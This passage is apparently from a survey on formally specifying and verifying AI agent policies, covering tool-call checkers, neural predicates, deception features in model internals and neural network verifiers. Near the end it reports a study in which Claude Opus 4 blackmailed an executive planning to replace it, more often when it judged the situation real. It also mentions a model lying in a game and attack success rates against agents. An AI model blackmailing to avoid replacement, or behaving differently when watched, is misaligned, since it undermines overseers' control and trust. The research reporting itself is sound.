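| The service, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% |
| The service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% |
| Language-model judge, three votes must agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% |
| Approve nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Approve everything | 1,131 | 558 | 67.0% |

The service approved only 15 per cent of the correct answers. Its ordinary accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42 per cent. About one in 18 of the answers it approved was wrong, so 99.4 per cent is not the probability that an approved answer is correct.

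An and colleagues acknowledge that a system can score higher on soundness by withholding approval. They defend the choice by arguing that an unapproved answer can be revised or sent to a human, while a wrong approval can do real harm. That is reasonable for a bank or an insurer, as long as its customers know which measure they are seeing.

Most of the advantage over the language-model judge came from requiring three translations to agree. With one translation, the service let through almost as many bad answers as the judge did.

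The solver can still find things that a language model misses. In the paper's example, a senior citizen with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season. The ordinary senior price is $35.75, and two Claude models accepted a chatbot's answer that the money wasn't enough. But the solver found that buying credits, at 60 cents for each dollar of admission, brings the total down to $35.34, even though using them reduces the senior discount.

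Nobody had reviewed the rules used in the main test. In a separate case study, a person spent several hours revising the formal version of the airline's refund policy. On 62 test questions, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of correct answers that the service approved rose from 25 to 45 per cent. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because only about a third of the questions had been kept out of the revision. The reviser also had to settle points that the policy left unclear, such as whether passengers delayed by five hours can claim a refund if they travelled anyway. An and colleagues don't report how accurately people judge the generated scenarios, so the benefit of the yes/no labels is still unmeasured.

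### Rules for tool calls

Tool calls avoid much of the translation problem. A tool call is a structured request that an agent sends to other software, such as one to refund 400 on a particular order. The amount and the order number are already values that a rule can use.

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) places a checker between an agent and its tools. The checker's rules are written in Lean and can permit a call, forbid it or attach a requirement to it. They can also refer to earlier events, such as whether the agent looked up an order before changing it. If a rule needs data that is missing, the checker blocks the call. Sankar and colleagues proved that the checker allows a call only if the call satisfies the formal policy.

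The checker takes facts about identity and approval from the company's systems, so a customer can't get a refund by typing that the manager has agreed. The proof assumes that these facts are correct, that the software connecting the checker to the company's records reports them accurately, and that no important call bypasses the checker.

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks. Without the checker, the agents made at least 33 calls that broke the formal policy and changed records. No such calls went through when the checker was used, which follows from the design because the checker blocks calls using the same policy that defines a violation. When the checker's refusals included explanations, task success was only slightly lower than without the checker (70.9 per cent compared with 72.7 per cent), and the difference was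 not significant.

On a second benchmark, DTap, the checker reduced the success of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent. Success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent, because the experiment gave the agents no permission to change anything. The checker examines only tool calls, so it can't stop harm in the text of a reply. Attacks that cause harm this way still succeeded in 30 per cent of customer-service and travel episodes with the checker, compared with 41 per cent without it.

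A language model helped draft the 45 rules for τ²-bench from written policies, and the researchers corrected them by hand. No one labelled solver-generated cases to obtain them. The researchers point out that the proofs can't catch a mistake made in drafting or correcting the rules.

The protection also depends on enforcing the rules. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) uses Amazon's service to generate formal rules for a financial agent, but only puts them in the agent's prompt, so the agent can ignore them. The share of factually correct answers still rose by 4.3 percentage points.

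*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives a reviewer a larger role. The tool writes policies in Cedar, a language for access rules that Amazon also uses to control agents. A language model divides the written requirements into small conditions. The reviewer sees each condition in plain English beside its source sentence and approves or rejects it. The tool then uses the approved conditions to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must deny. A language model writes the policy, and a solver checks it against these limits.

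In the paper's example, a musician shares an album with her band and producer, and nobody may download an embargoed track. When Vatsa and colleagues deliberately removed the embargo rule from the finished policy, the solver generated a request in which the producer downloads one. A person could easily judge this case, but the tool sends such cases to the language model to repair the policy. The reviewer approves conditions and is never asked to label requests.

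The solver guarantees that the finished policy stays within the approved limits. On 200 tasks with a known correct policy, AutoCedar produced an equivalent policy for 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs didn't finish. In the other 19 failures, the policy met its limits but the limits were wrong, usually because they required the policy to allow requests that it should have denied. A reviewer who saw one of those requests might well have noticed the mistake, since people in PICK's access-control study did better judging requests than choosing between policies. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested their tool with human reviewers.

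### Rules that produce training labels

Developers can also apply formal rules earlier, when they prepare a model's training data. In preference training, the model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better response in each pair labelled. Lyu and Rahmani (2026) use rules to produce these labels in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*.

A language model first assigns ten attributes to each prompt and response. One is the prompt's topic, chosen from a list of ten, and the others are yes/no properties, such as whether the prompt asks for step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Properties that a trained model decides are called neural predicates. *SCOPE* (2026) also uses them to turn written policies into programs. Eight hand-written rules then place each response in one of five categories, ranked from "helpful compliance"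 down to "harmful compliance". The response in the higher category is preferred.

The attributes have 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 possible combinations. A solver proved that rules with different outcomes never apply to the same combination, and a full enumeration found 476 combinations to which no rule applies. The rules imply that 384 of these have the topic "out of scope". The other 92 involve prompts on a sensitive topic that don't ask for a method or steps and have no educational, historical or fictional framing. For example, if a prompt simply asks what a nerve agent is, the system produces no label for either a refusal or an informative answer.

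A developer could fill many of these gaps by judging examples, but nobody in the study did. The solver's combinations would not have been enough, because a person also needs an actual prompt and response to judge.

Given the attributes, the rules determine every label, so Lyu and Rahmani could recompute all 465 training labels without calling a language model again. But the rules don't guarantee that the attributes are correct. Six people annotated 200 prompts for comparison. On whether a prompt asked for step-by-step instructions, the model's answer matched theirs in 76 per cent of the cases that could be scored. In all 43 disagreements, the model marked the prompt as asking for steps and the people did not.

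A single error of this kind can reverse a label. For example, when a user asks a historical question about a sensitive topic, an informative answer counts as helpful compliance and a refusal as unjustified, so the answer is preferred. If the model wrongly classifies the question as a request for steps, the answer counts as harmful compliance and the refusal as justified, so training rewards the refusal.

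Lyu and Rahmani used the labels to train Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google. Its refusal rate fell from 45.2 to 40.8 per cent on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and from 86.1 to 85.0 per cent on toxic prompts. The solver's proof that the rules never conflict applies to the labelling, not to the trained model.

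## Can the vocabulary describe what a language model does?

Each predicate in the refund rule has an exact definition. "Amount at most 100" means amount ≤ 100, which a solver can evaluate. But people often complain that a language model's reply was misleading or condescending, and nobody can write a formula over words that picks out such replies. A list of banned phrases would miss most of them and catch harmless replies that contain a banned phrase.

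### One new predicate

Suppose the developer also wants the refund agent's refusals to be honest. If we treat every conversation without a refund as a refusal, this takes one more predicate:

- d: the reply misleads the customer

The new requirement is ¬r ⇒ ¬d, and a refusal can break it even if it is true. Suppose a customer who hasn't verified their identity asks for 60 back, and the agent replies, "I'm afraid we can't refund this order." This is true for now, but the customer will probably conclude that they can never have the money, when they only need to verify their identity.

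The developer would reject this reply straight away, but it is difficult to get the solver to produce it. ConstructFormula queries the solver for a behaviour in which, say, v, m and r are false and s and d are true. To make s true, the solver picks an amount, such as 60. It has no definition of d, so it treats d as a Boolean variable and sets it to true. The developer then gets a test case with the word "misleading" where the reply should be. They can reject that too, but they are then judging a general principle, and the method relies on people being better at judging concrete cases.

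The solver also has no general way to rule out impossible combinations. Arithmetic does this for amounts, but if the vocabulary contained "the reply gives the true reason" and "the reply gives no reason", the solver could make both true. A developer can exclude such pairs by hand, but must find them all and avoid excluding pairs that are possible. For example, the refusal above is misleading and contains only true statements. A developer who assumed those two descriptions were contradictory and excluded the pair would remove every half-truth from the test cases.

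Somebody could write the missing reply, but they would then need to confirm that it belongs to the intended class. Suppose a writer aiming for a misleading refusal produces "We can't refund this order until you verify your identity." This isn't misleading, so the developer correctly labels it "yes". ConstructFormula records that label against the intended class, and the finished formula permits misleading refusals to unverified customers with small claims.

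The adequacy test fails for a related reason. MakeAdequate needs an equivalence theory, so the developer would have to list, as formulae, every difference in wording that might matter. "These two replies mean the same" is not a formula, and without formulae the solver has no fine classes to go through.

### A trained network as a predicate

The main repair is to let a trained model decide the predicate. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced this idea to formal verification. Their example is a network f that steers a car from camera images and should slow down at stop signs. Defining a stop sign in terms of pixels is hopeless, and as they point out, anyone who could do it wouldn't need machine learning. They instead train a second network g to recognise stop signs, and write the requirement as

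g(x) = yes ⇒ f(x) = decelerate

where x is the image. The network g is a neural predicate, or in their terms a "specification network".

A solver can work with this because a small neural network is itself a formula. Each neuron adds up its inputs X₁, …, Xₙ, multiplied by fixed weights, and passes on the total if it is positive:

Y = w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ
X = Y if Y > 0, and X = 0 otherwise

Xie and colleagues write these two lines for every neuron in both networks, add the conditions g(x) = yes and f(x) ≠ decelerate, and give everything to the solver. If the solver finds values that satisfy all of these constraints, they include the pixels of an image on which the car fails to slow down. If it returns "unsat", no such image exists.

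This solves the first two of the refund agent's problems. The solver generates the complete test case, and the predicate is certain to be true of it, though only in the sense that g outputs "yes". But the networks in the experiments were tiny. The ones for recognising handwritten digits had three hidden layers of ten neurons each, with about 8,000 weights in total. A language model has billions of weights, far too many for this technique.

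Some of the test cases were also unsuitable for a person to judge. In one experiment, Xie and colleagues used a solver to search for digits that a network classified with too little confidence. Without further restrictions, the counterexamples tended to be random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. The researchers then added a third kind of network, an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce images like those in its training data and does badly on anything else. When they required the autoencoder to reproduce each counterexample well, the images became more recognisable. A solver searching for misleading replies would probably need a similar restriction, since most strings of words are gibberish.

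### Predicates that a language model judges

For text, current systems ask a language model whether the predicate holds. Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, combine such judgements with the solver Z3. One of their examples is a moderation policy under which a message is disruptive if it addresses a group, the group is defined by something like ethnicity or gender, and the message is biased, violent or genocidal. Their program, Logitext, finds a message for a given combination like this:

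1. Z3 chooses a truth value for every clause, so that the policy's logic holds.
2. A language model writes a message to match.
3. A language model judges each clause on the finished message. If some come out wrong, the writer receives a list of them and tries again.
4. After a fixed number of failures, the program rules out that combination and Z3 chooses another.

This would give the refund developer an actual reply to read, and step 3 would catch many replies in the wrong class. But "unsat" no longer has its old meaning. Logitext returns it when no combinations are left, and a combination can drop out just because the language model failed to write a suitable text. Replies that mislead using only true statements are hard to write, so they could easily be lost this way. Step 3 also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the same model writes and judges the replies, a misunderstanding of "misleading"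 affects both the writing and the judging.

### SCOPE

*SCOPE*, by Mazza and Levi, is the most detailed test so far of neural predicates on written policies. Their system turns a policy in plain English into a program with three kinds of parts. The predicates are questions with a fixed set of answers, usually yes and no, which a small language model answers without reasoning first. The extractors are ordinary functions that count words or cut out part of the input. The composition code, written in Python, selects the text for each predicate and combines the answers.

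For instance, one policy requires an agent to refuse political questions politely and in at most ten words. Its program has three predicates (is the topic political, did the agent refuse, was the refusal polite) and an extractor that counts words. Python also lets a program repeat a question for every turn in a conversation, or skip it unless an earlier answer makes it relevant.

The search for a program starts with a single predicate that contains the whole policy, plus between 39 and 103 examples labelled by people. In each round, a strong model examines the program's mistakes and revises it. Two adversaries then look for new examples on which the program departs from the policy:

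- The systemic adversary reads the whole program and looks for clauses that it omits or combines wrongly. In one task, the program had to check a critic's reasons for rejecting fitness messages. One message had two sentences where the rules allowed one, but the critic wrongly described it as three statements joined by semicolons. The code confirmed that the message was too long and never looked at the critic's description.
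- The local adversary tests one predicate at a time. In a task about when to hand a customer to a human, it produced a conversation about a blender that never arrived. The customer asks for a refund, then reports that the courier has marked the parcel as delivered and signed for, and asks again. Under the policy, this new information means that the second request doesn't count as a repetition. The predicate had described "new information" too narrowly and counted it.

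A "teacher" model reads the full policy and labels each new example without seeing the adversary's intended label. The example is added only if the two labels agree. The adversaries and the teacher were all Claude Opus 4.8, so they could misread the policy in the same way, and this filter would not catch the error. The filter also discards examples on which two readings of the policy differ, which are probably the ones a developer should see.

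Mazza and Levi tested the system on four tasks. The first three results columns in the table are for the same small model, GPT-5.4 nano. The last is for GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, which was given the whole policy. The scores are percentages of correct verdicts, except on the last task, where they measure the overlap between the chosen and correct sets.

| Task | Small model alone | Best other method | SCOPE | GPT-5.5 alone |
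|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit a critic of fitness messages | 60 | 83 | 85 | 94 |
| Check whether an agent rightly handed over to a human | 56 | 86 | 82 | 89 |
| Check a research agent's plan | 59 | 75 | 87 | 89 |
| Find which dashboard tiles a user means | 38 | 68 | 78 | 82 |

Breaking the policy into smaller questions clearly helps a weak model. Most of the improvement doesn't depend on the adversaries. Without them, the programs scored 78, 82, 81 and 74, and adding them raised the scores by four to six points on three tasks but not on the handover task. The finished programs also worked with other models. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answering the predicates, they beat GPT-5.5 on the handover and dashboard tasks.

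The verdicts were also more stable. Over five runs of the dashboard task, the two best open models running these programs changed their answer at least once on 5 to 7 per cent of cases, compared with 37 per cent for GPT-5.5. Mazza and Levi measured this on only one task. Stable verdicts are also not necessarily accurate, since a predicate with the wrong wording can give the same wrong answer every time.

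They acknowledge that using a strong model in place of a solver "sacrifices formal guarantees for applicability to policies no solver accepts". Whether a program is correct depends on how the teacher reads the policy, and they describe verifying such programs as an open problem. Their method also starts from a written policy, whereas elicitation is supposed to produce one.

### When a predicate comes out both true and false

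Language models can contradict themselves, which is a problem in ordinary logic because anything follows from a contradiction. If a model classified a reply as both misleading and not misleading, a reasoner that accepted both claims could prove something unrelated, such as that the agent had paid a refund.

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues use a logic in which contradictions don't spread like this (*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, 2026, an extension of their 2025 conference paper). For each basic statement, they separately ask a language model whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it. The four possible results are verified, refuted, both and neither.

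On factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, three leading models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick) both verified and refuted the same answer 31 per cent of the time, and did neither 11 per cent of the time. On the remaining 58 per cent, their judgements scored 0.74 out of 1, compared with 0.66 when they had to choose between true and false for every answer. Newer models may well contradict themselves less. For the refund agent, a result of "both" or "neither" on d would be a good reason to ask the developer.

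Allen and colleagues also prove that their reasoning remains sound and complete when a language model supplies the truth values, meaning that it derives everything that follows logically and nothing else. The proof needs each statement to keep the same truth value, so the program stores the model's first result and reuses it. This makes the result consistent but no more likely to be right. The paper makes clear that the theorem doesn't cover whether the truth values are correct.

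### How errors add up

Suppose a program makes five independent judgements about a reply, each right 95 per cent of the time. All five are right with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

How much this matters depends on how the program combines the five judgements. Suppose each is about a different way to mislead, such as stating something false or hiding an option, and the program rejects a reply if any of them comes out true. An honest reply passes only if all five judgements are right, so the program wrongly rejects 23 per cent of honest replies. A reply with one fault gets through only if the program misses that fault and is right about the other four, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or about 4 per cent.

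Oh and colleagues saw errors disappear in this way. They had a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, apply a fuller version of the moderation policy to each message 100 times. For most messages, the model misjudged at least one clause, but these errors often didn't change the final verdict. If a message attacks an ethnic group, for example, it doesn't matter if the model also misclassifies it as being about gender, because the policy requires only one such characteristic.

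The same experiment gives a reason to doubt the independence assumption. The model usually judged a clause on a given message either correctly in all 100 runs or incorrectly in all 100, so asking again and taking a majority vote wouldn't help much. But a clause that the model consistently misjudges is easier to find and reword. Errors in single clauses were the main reason Logitext sometimes did worse than giving a model the whole document. On a task about certification in supply-chain disclosures, Logitext scored 33 per cent, while giving the model the whole document scored 72 per cent.

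These figures understate the damage such errors do during elicitation. A wrong predicate then puts a test case in the wrong class, and ConstructFormula applies the developer's answer to everything in that class. When a finished specification is in use, a wrong predicate affects only one verdict.

### What can still be checked?

A formula over amounts and approvals gives everyone the same verdict on the same case, and a solver can reason about all cases at once. Neural predicates preserve part of this, because a solver can still prove properties of how the predicates combine, such as that two rules never conflict. A person can also read SCOPE's composition code and find a gap like the one in the fitness task. When a verdict looks wrong, they can see which predicate caused it and what text that predicate received.

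SCOPE splits policies into more predicates when the model answering them is weak, so a stronger model leaves less to inspect. With the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, the search for a fitness program ended with a single predicate, a reworded version of the policy. It was more accurate than the original wording (93 per cent against 87), but the "specification" was then just a long question to a language model, with no logic to check.

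The best available evidence of a predicate's accuracy is its error rate on cases that people have judged, but that rate applies only to cases like those in the sample. Xie and colleagues note that tiny changes to an input can completely change a neural network's output, and this is also true of a network used as a predicate. Their solver searches for an image that g classifies as a stop sign and on which f fails to slow down. The result may be a real stop sign that f fails to slow down for, or a hedge that g has misclassified, so a person has to look at the image to tell which network is wrong.

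The predicate and the system may also make the same mistake, in which case no disagreement shows up. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training the two on different data, and preferably with different designs. This is harder for language models, because many of them learn from much the same public text. If a developer also trains the agent to satisfy the predicate, the agent may learn to do so with misleading replies.

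### Could the vocabulary come from inside the model?

If a model represents deception in its internal activity, a predicate could test for that representation directly. Researchers look for such representations with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a model's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large collection. They hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. A predicate could then be "feature 4,112 is above 0.5", which is at least an exact condition on numbers.

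*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) offers some encouraging evidence. It reports a few features that are strongly active when a model is instructed to be truthful and nearly inactive when it is instructed to deceive, or the reverse. However, the researchers picked the features that differed most between the two conditions. These features might track the instruction rather than the deception, and an agent that misleads customers usually has no instruction to do so.

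Comparisons with simpler methods have been disappointing. The usual alternative is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's raw activity. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that probes built on features had no real advantage over well-chosen ordinary ones. The features also worked poorly for complex concepts and on data unlike the training data. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (July 2026) similarly found that features did about as well as raw activity, or slightly worse, at detecting lies by Gemma 2 27B, except in some tests where the model was under pressure to cause harm.

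Another problem is that the features' labels may be wrong. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play a game in which it lied about which side it was on. When they turned features with automatically generated labels such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods" all the way down, it went on lying. A feature could still detect lies without causing them, so this result doesn't rule out using such a feature as a predicate, but the researchers suspect that some labels are wrong. In *SAFER* (2025), GPT-4o rates how relevant each feature is to safety, so the label "safety-related" depends on a language model's judgement even though the feature values are exact.

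Features often respond to several things at once. *ConceptGuard* (2025) aimed to write rules against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) using features as the terms. Of the 134 features with a clear meaning, 131 responded strongly to prompts about illegal and dangerous activities, which makes it hard to write a rule that singles out one kind of attack. The autoencoder read only the model's first block, where features tend to be simple, so features from later blocks might distinguish attacks better. But there may be no fixed set of concepts to find. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), a larger autoencoder adds concepts that a smaller one missed and may also learn narrower, combined versions of the same ones, so the vocabulary depends on the autoencoder's size.

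Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, using a method it calls natural language autoencoders. This text could reveal dishonest reasoning that doesn't appear in a reply. Someone would still have to decide whether the text describes an attempt to mislead. If a language model decides, it acts as another neural predicate with a different input.

Even a perfect deception feature wouldn't be the same as d. If the company gave the refund agent an out-of-date policy, the agent could sincerely tell customers something false. Its replies would be misleading even if nothing inside the model corresponded to deception. Whether a reply misleads depends on the facts and on what the customer will conclude, both of which are outside the model.

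### Finding a missing predicate

Suppose the developer has a reliable way to decide d. An unverified customer asks for 60 back, and the developer sees two possible refusals:

- "I can't refund this until you've verified your identity. Here's the link."
- "As most customers manage to understand, I can't refund this until you've verified your identity. Here's the link."

They accept the first reply and reject the second. Neither reply is misleading, and v, s, m and r are the same in both cases, so the two are in the same class. This suggests that the vocabulary lacks a predicate for condescension, just as it lacked one for a manager's approval.

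With neural predicates, however, such a pair doesn't prove there is a gap. The model may have misjudged d for one of the replies, in which case the two belong in different classes. The developer can check this by judging d for both replies themselves, and can also label both again in case they mislabelled one.

If the gap is real, somebody has to describe the difference between the two replies. The compiler tool described earlier could search for a formula that captured such a difference. Here, the candidates are English descriptions, and many fit. "Condescending", "sarcastic" and "mentions other customers" all separate these two replies, but they would lead to different specifications. The developer can choose between them by judging further cases, such as a friendly refusal that mentions other customers.

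A lack of such pairs proves very little, even if the developer labels many replies per class rather than one, as ConstructFormula does. If 5 per cent of the replies in a class are condescending, a random sample of 20 has a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of including none. The share of condescending replies may be close to zero if a polite language model writes the test replies. MakeAdequate could stop after working through a finite list of fine classes, but there is no complete list of the ways replies can differ.

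SCOPE's systemic adversary looks for missing predicates by comparing the program with the written policy. It can detect that no predicate covers condescension if the policy forbids it. But if the developer never thought of condescension, it won't be in the policy, and they will discover that they mind it only when they see a condescending reply.

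## Can one test case stand for a whole class when the system is learned?

Suppose the developer has an adequate vocabulary and has answered every question correctly, so that r ⇒ v ∧ (s ∨ m) is exactly the rule they want. They still don't know whether the agent follows it. Reusing the classes to test the agent, with one request of each kind, tells them very little about a language model, although this method can work for ordinary software.

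### A claim about the developer and a claim about the system

Adequacy means that the developer wants every behaviour in a class to get the same label. This can be true even if no agent has ever produced those behaviours.

Testing the agent with one case per class assumes that if it handles one request properly, it will handle every request in that class properly. The predicates v, s and m divide requests into eight classes. Suppose the agent refuses to pay 400 to an unverified customer. It might still pay another who writes in Portuguese or needs the money for a funeral. The developer's labels establish that the agent should refuse these requests too, but not that it will.

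Software testers often make the same assumption, and for some programs it is justified. A refund program might contain this line:

refund = verified and (amount <= 100 or approved)

The line of code uses only three facts, so it can't treat two requests of the same kind differently. Eight tests cover everything it can do, and anyone can check by reading the code. A language model processes the whole conversation, so its decision may depend on the customer's tone or on a remark twenty messages earlier, and no line of code shows which details matter.

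### How much language models vary within a class

Researchers usually measure this by rewording a question without changing its meaning. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) did this with multiple-choice benchmarks. On average, models gave the same answer to every version for 70 to 85 per cent of questions, and chose two, three or four different answers for the rest.

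A more recent result looks more reassuring. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models whether to attend first to a living being or to an object. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 prompts, and 262 pairs remained after two other models compared each new version with the original. Across the four models tested, the rewording caused no statistically reliable change in how often they put the living being first.

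However, this is a result about averages, and an average can stay the same while individual answers change in both directions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models often answer a question correctly but fail on a rewording, and that many also fail on the original but succeed on a rewording. These changes may cancel out in a benchmark score, but a developer who tests only one wording could still draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

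Some of the apparent inconsistency may come from bad paraphrases. The check in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* removed 23 of the 285 prompts (8 per cent), despite strict rewriting instructions. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) criticises an earlier test for having no such check. It also cites research in which performance varied by up to 45 per cent between equivalent prompts, often with a large gap between the best and worst wording.

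A model can also respond differently to exactly the same words, because it normally chooses each word partly at random, so one test can't settle how an agent handles even a single request. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared this variation with the variation between responses to different wordings. It took 30 queries in five versions each, used 42 models to generate 20 responses per prompt, and scored how similar the responses were in meaning. The average similarity was 0.821 for the same wording and 0.781 for different wordings, so most of the variation occurred without any change in wording. This measure doesn't show whether a response is acceptable. "I've refunded your 400" and "I can't refund your 400" would probably score as quite similar. Verdicts vary too, as GPT-5.5's did in the SCOPE experiments.

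A model's decision can also depend on the user's identity. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should train language models to be consistent, cites evidence that models respond differently to the same prompt depending on the user's perceived race, gender or socioeconomic status. The refund vocabulary includes none of these attributes, and the developer presumably doesn't want them to affect the decision. The paper suggests adding a term to the training objective that favours equivalent answers to equivalent questions. That should reduce the variation but can't guarantee that none remains.

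A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. It did so in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in an evaluation. The researchers didn't control which of these the model believed, so the belief may not explain the whole difference. The same problem could still affect solver-generated tests, which can look artificial. For example, a refund of 0.01 to a customer called "A" can satisfy the solver's constraints but is unlikely to come up in a real conversation.

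### How engineers settle the question for ordinary software

The strongest method is proof, which has recently become much faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. Such work used to take experts years.

Anthropic started with fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. It restated what these tests check as formal properties, Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 places where a test enters a library and show that no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion at any of them. The proofs assume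 a simplified model of the processor and of Linux, and the libraries may have other kinds of bugs.

In a second project, *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) covered more than crashes. They proved that the code behind the messaging app Signal has several security properties, such as keeping old messages secret if someone later steals a key. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that the proof checker cannot verify.

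Anthropic didn't need to ask anyone whether a program should avoid crashing, because almost everyone wants that, but a refund rule has to come from the company. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications and models of the system become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, but the Signal project supports their claim, since its agent for writing specifications needed human guidance while the agents that wrote the proofs worked on their own. Easier proofs therefore make elicitation more useful for ordinary code.

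Proofs about the software that runs a language model don't help much with the model's conduct. An engineer could prove that the software never crashes and does its arithmetic correctly, but the model's decisions depend on its weights.

### Learning a model of a program and checking it against the code

When a program is too complicated to compare with a specification directly, engineers can first learn a simpler model of it. This raises an equivalence question of its own: does the learned model cover everything the program does? For ordinary code, a machine can answer that. Jeppu, Melham and Kroening, in *Active Learning of Abstract System Models from Traces using Model Checking*, do it like this:

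1. They run the program on random inputs and record traces of what it does.
2. A learning algorithm builds an automaton, a diagram of states and the transitions between them, that allows all the recorded traces.
3. For each state, they write down a condition: after any step that leads into this state, the program's next step must match one of the transitions out of it.
4. A model checker searches the program's source code for a step that breaks one of these conditions. If it finds one, they add a new trace and return to step 2.

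One of their examples is a controller for a home cooling system. The finished automaton has two states, on and off, and switches between them when the temperature crosses a threshold. If all the recorded runs took place on hot days, the first automaton would have no transition from on to off, but the code would contain one, and the model checker would find it.

Once every condition holds, the automaton allows everything the program can do. So if no path through the automaton violates the specification, the program can't violate it either. This is true even though the automaton may also allow things the program never does.

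Jeppu and colleagues also tried learning from a million random inputs per program, without the model checker. The learning algorithm crashed on seven benchmarks, and for half of the others the automaton missed some of the program's behaviour. The benchmarks were example control programs, much simpler than a language model. But some runs with the model checker reached the ten-hour time limit before it had settled every condition.

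If the source code isn't available, the alternative is conformance testing, which generates test cases from a specification and checks the system's results against it. *Model Learning and Model-Based Testing*, by Aichernig, Mostowski and colleagues, defines a perfect set of tests as one that never rejects a system that conforms and can reject every system that doesn't. The W-method, a classic procedure, produces such a set for finite automata if the tester knows the maximum number of states the system could have. The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of states the system may have beyond those in the tester's model. With ten possible inputs, each additional state multiplies the number of tests by about ten.

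Neither approach works for a language model. The W-method needs a limit on the number of states, and nobody knows a useful one. A typical model also has about 100,000 possible input tokens (words or parts of words), so each additional state would multiply the number of tests by roughly that number. The model checker would have to analyse the language model's weights.

### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

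Some tools do analyse a network's weights, and an annual competition compares them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. Within a time limit, the tool must either prove that the condition holds for every input in the range or find a counterexample.

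The leading tools calculate ranges. Suppose a neuron computes 2X₁ − X₂, where X₁ is between 0.4 and 0.5 and X₂ is between 0.1 and 0.2. Its result must be between 0.6 and 0.9. The tool repeats this for every neuron, layer by layer, until it has a range for the outputs. If the condition holds throughout that range, the proof is complete. The ranges are often too wide to show whether the condition holds, because the calculation discards information about how the neurons depend on one another. The tool then splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, and the number of cases can grow very quickly.

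The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, and its developers built it in two months using Claude Code. Some of the networks in the competition were:

| Network | Parameters | What the tool had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance adviser for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice is right for whole ranges of aircraft positions and speeds |
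| Vision transformers for small photos | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 |
| VGG16, a photo classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if certain pixels change (from one pixel to all of them) |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence gets the right label |

A proof like this would allow one test to stand for a whole class. If a tool proves that a photo's label can't change when the pixels change slightly, then one correct answer covers all the nearby photos too. But the classes are very small, and proofs can be difficult even for these. When one of the organisers tested six image classifiers that researchers had trained to be provable, 2,994 of the 60,000 problems were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

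The sentence classifiers come closest to the refund agent's problem. One of them recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Its benchmark starts with one such question and a set of rewordings, some made by changing letters or words and some written by a language model. A network called Sentence-BERT turns each rewording into a list of numbers, which is then reduced to 30 and treated as a point. The region to verify is the smallest box that contains all these points. If the proof succeeds, the classifier is certain to give all these rewordings the same label.

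However, a new rewording may fall outside the box. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not how Sentence-BERT turns a sentence into a point. Even when the chatbot recognises the question, it must still give the honest answer the developer wants.

A proof about the refund agent itself would be much harder. A language model with 100 billion weights is about 700 times the size of VGG16. It also runs the whole network for each token of a reply, so a verifier would have to follow hundreds of runs, each depending on the tokens chosen before it. The class "all polite requests from unverified customers" is not a range of numbers, and a requirement such as honesty has no formula for the tool to prove. Faster verifiers would help with the size and the number of runs, but someone would still have to define the class and the requirement formally.

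### Extracting an automaton from a network

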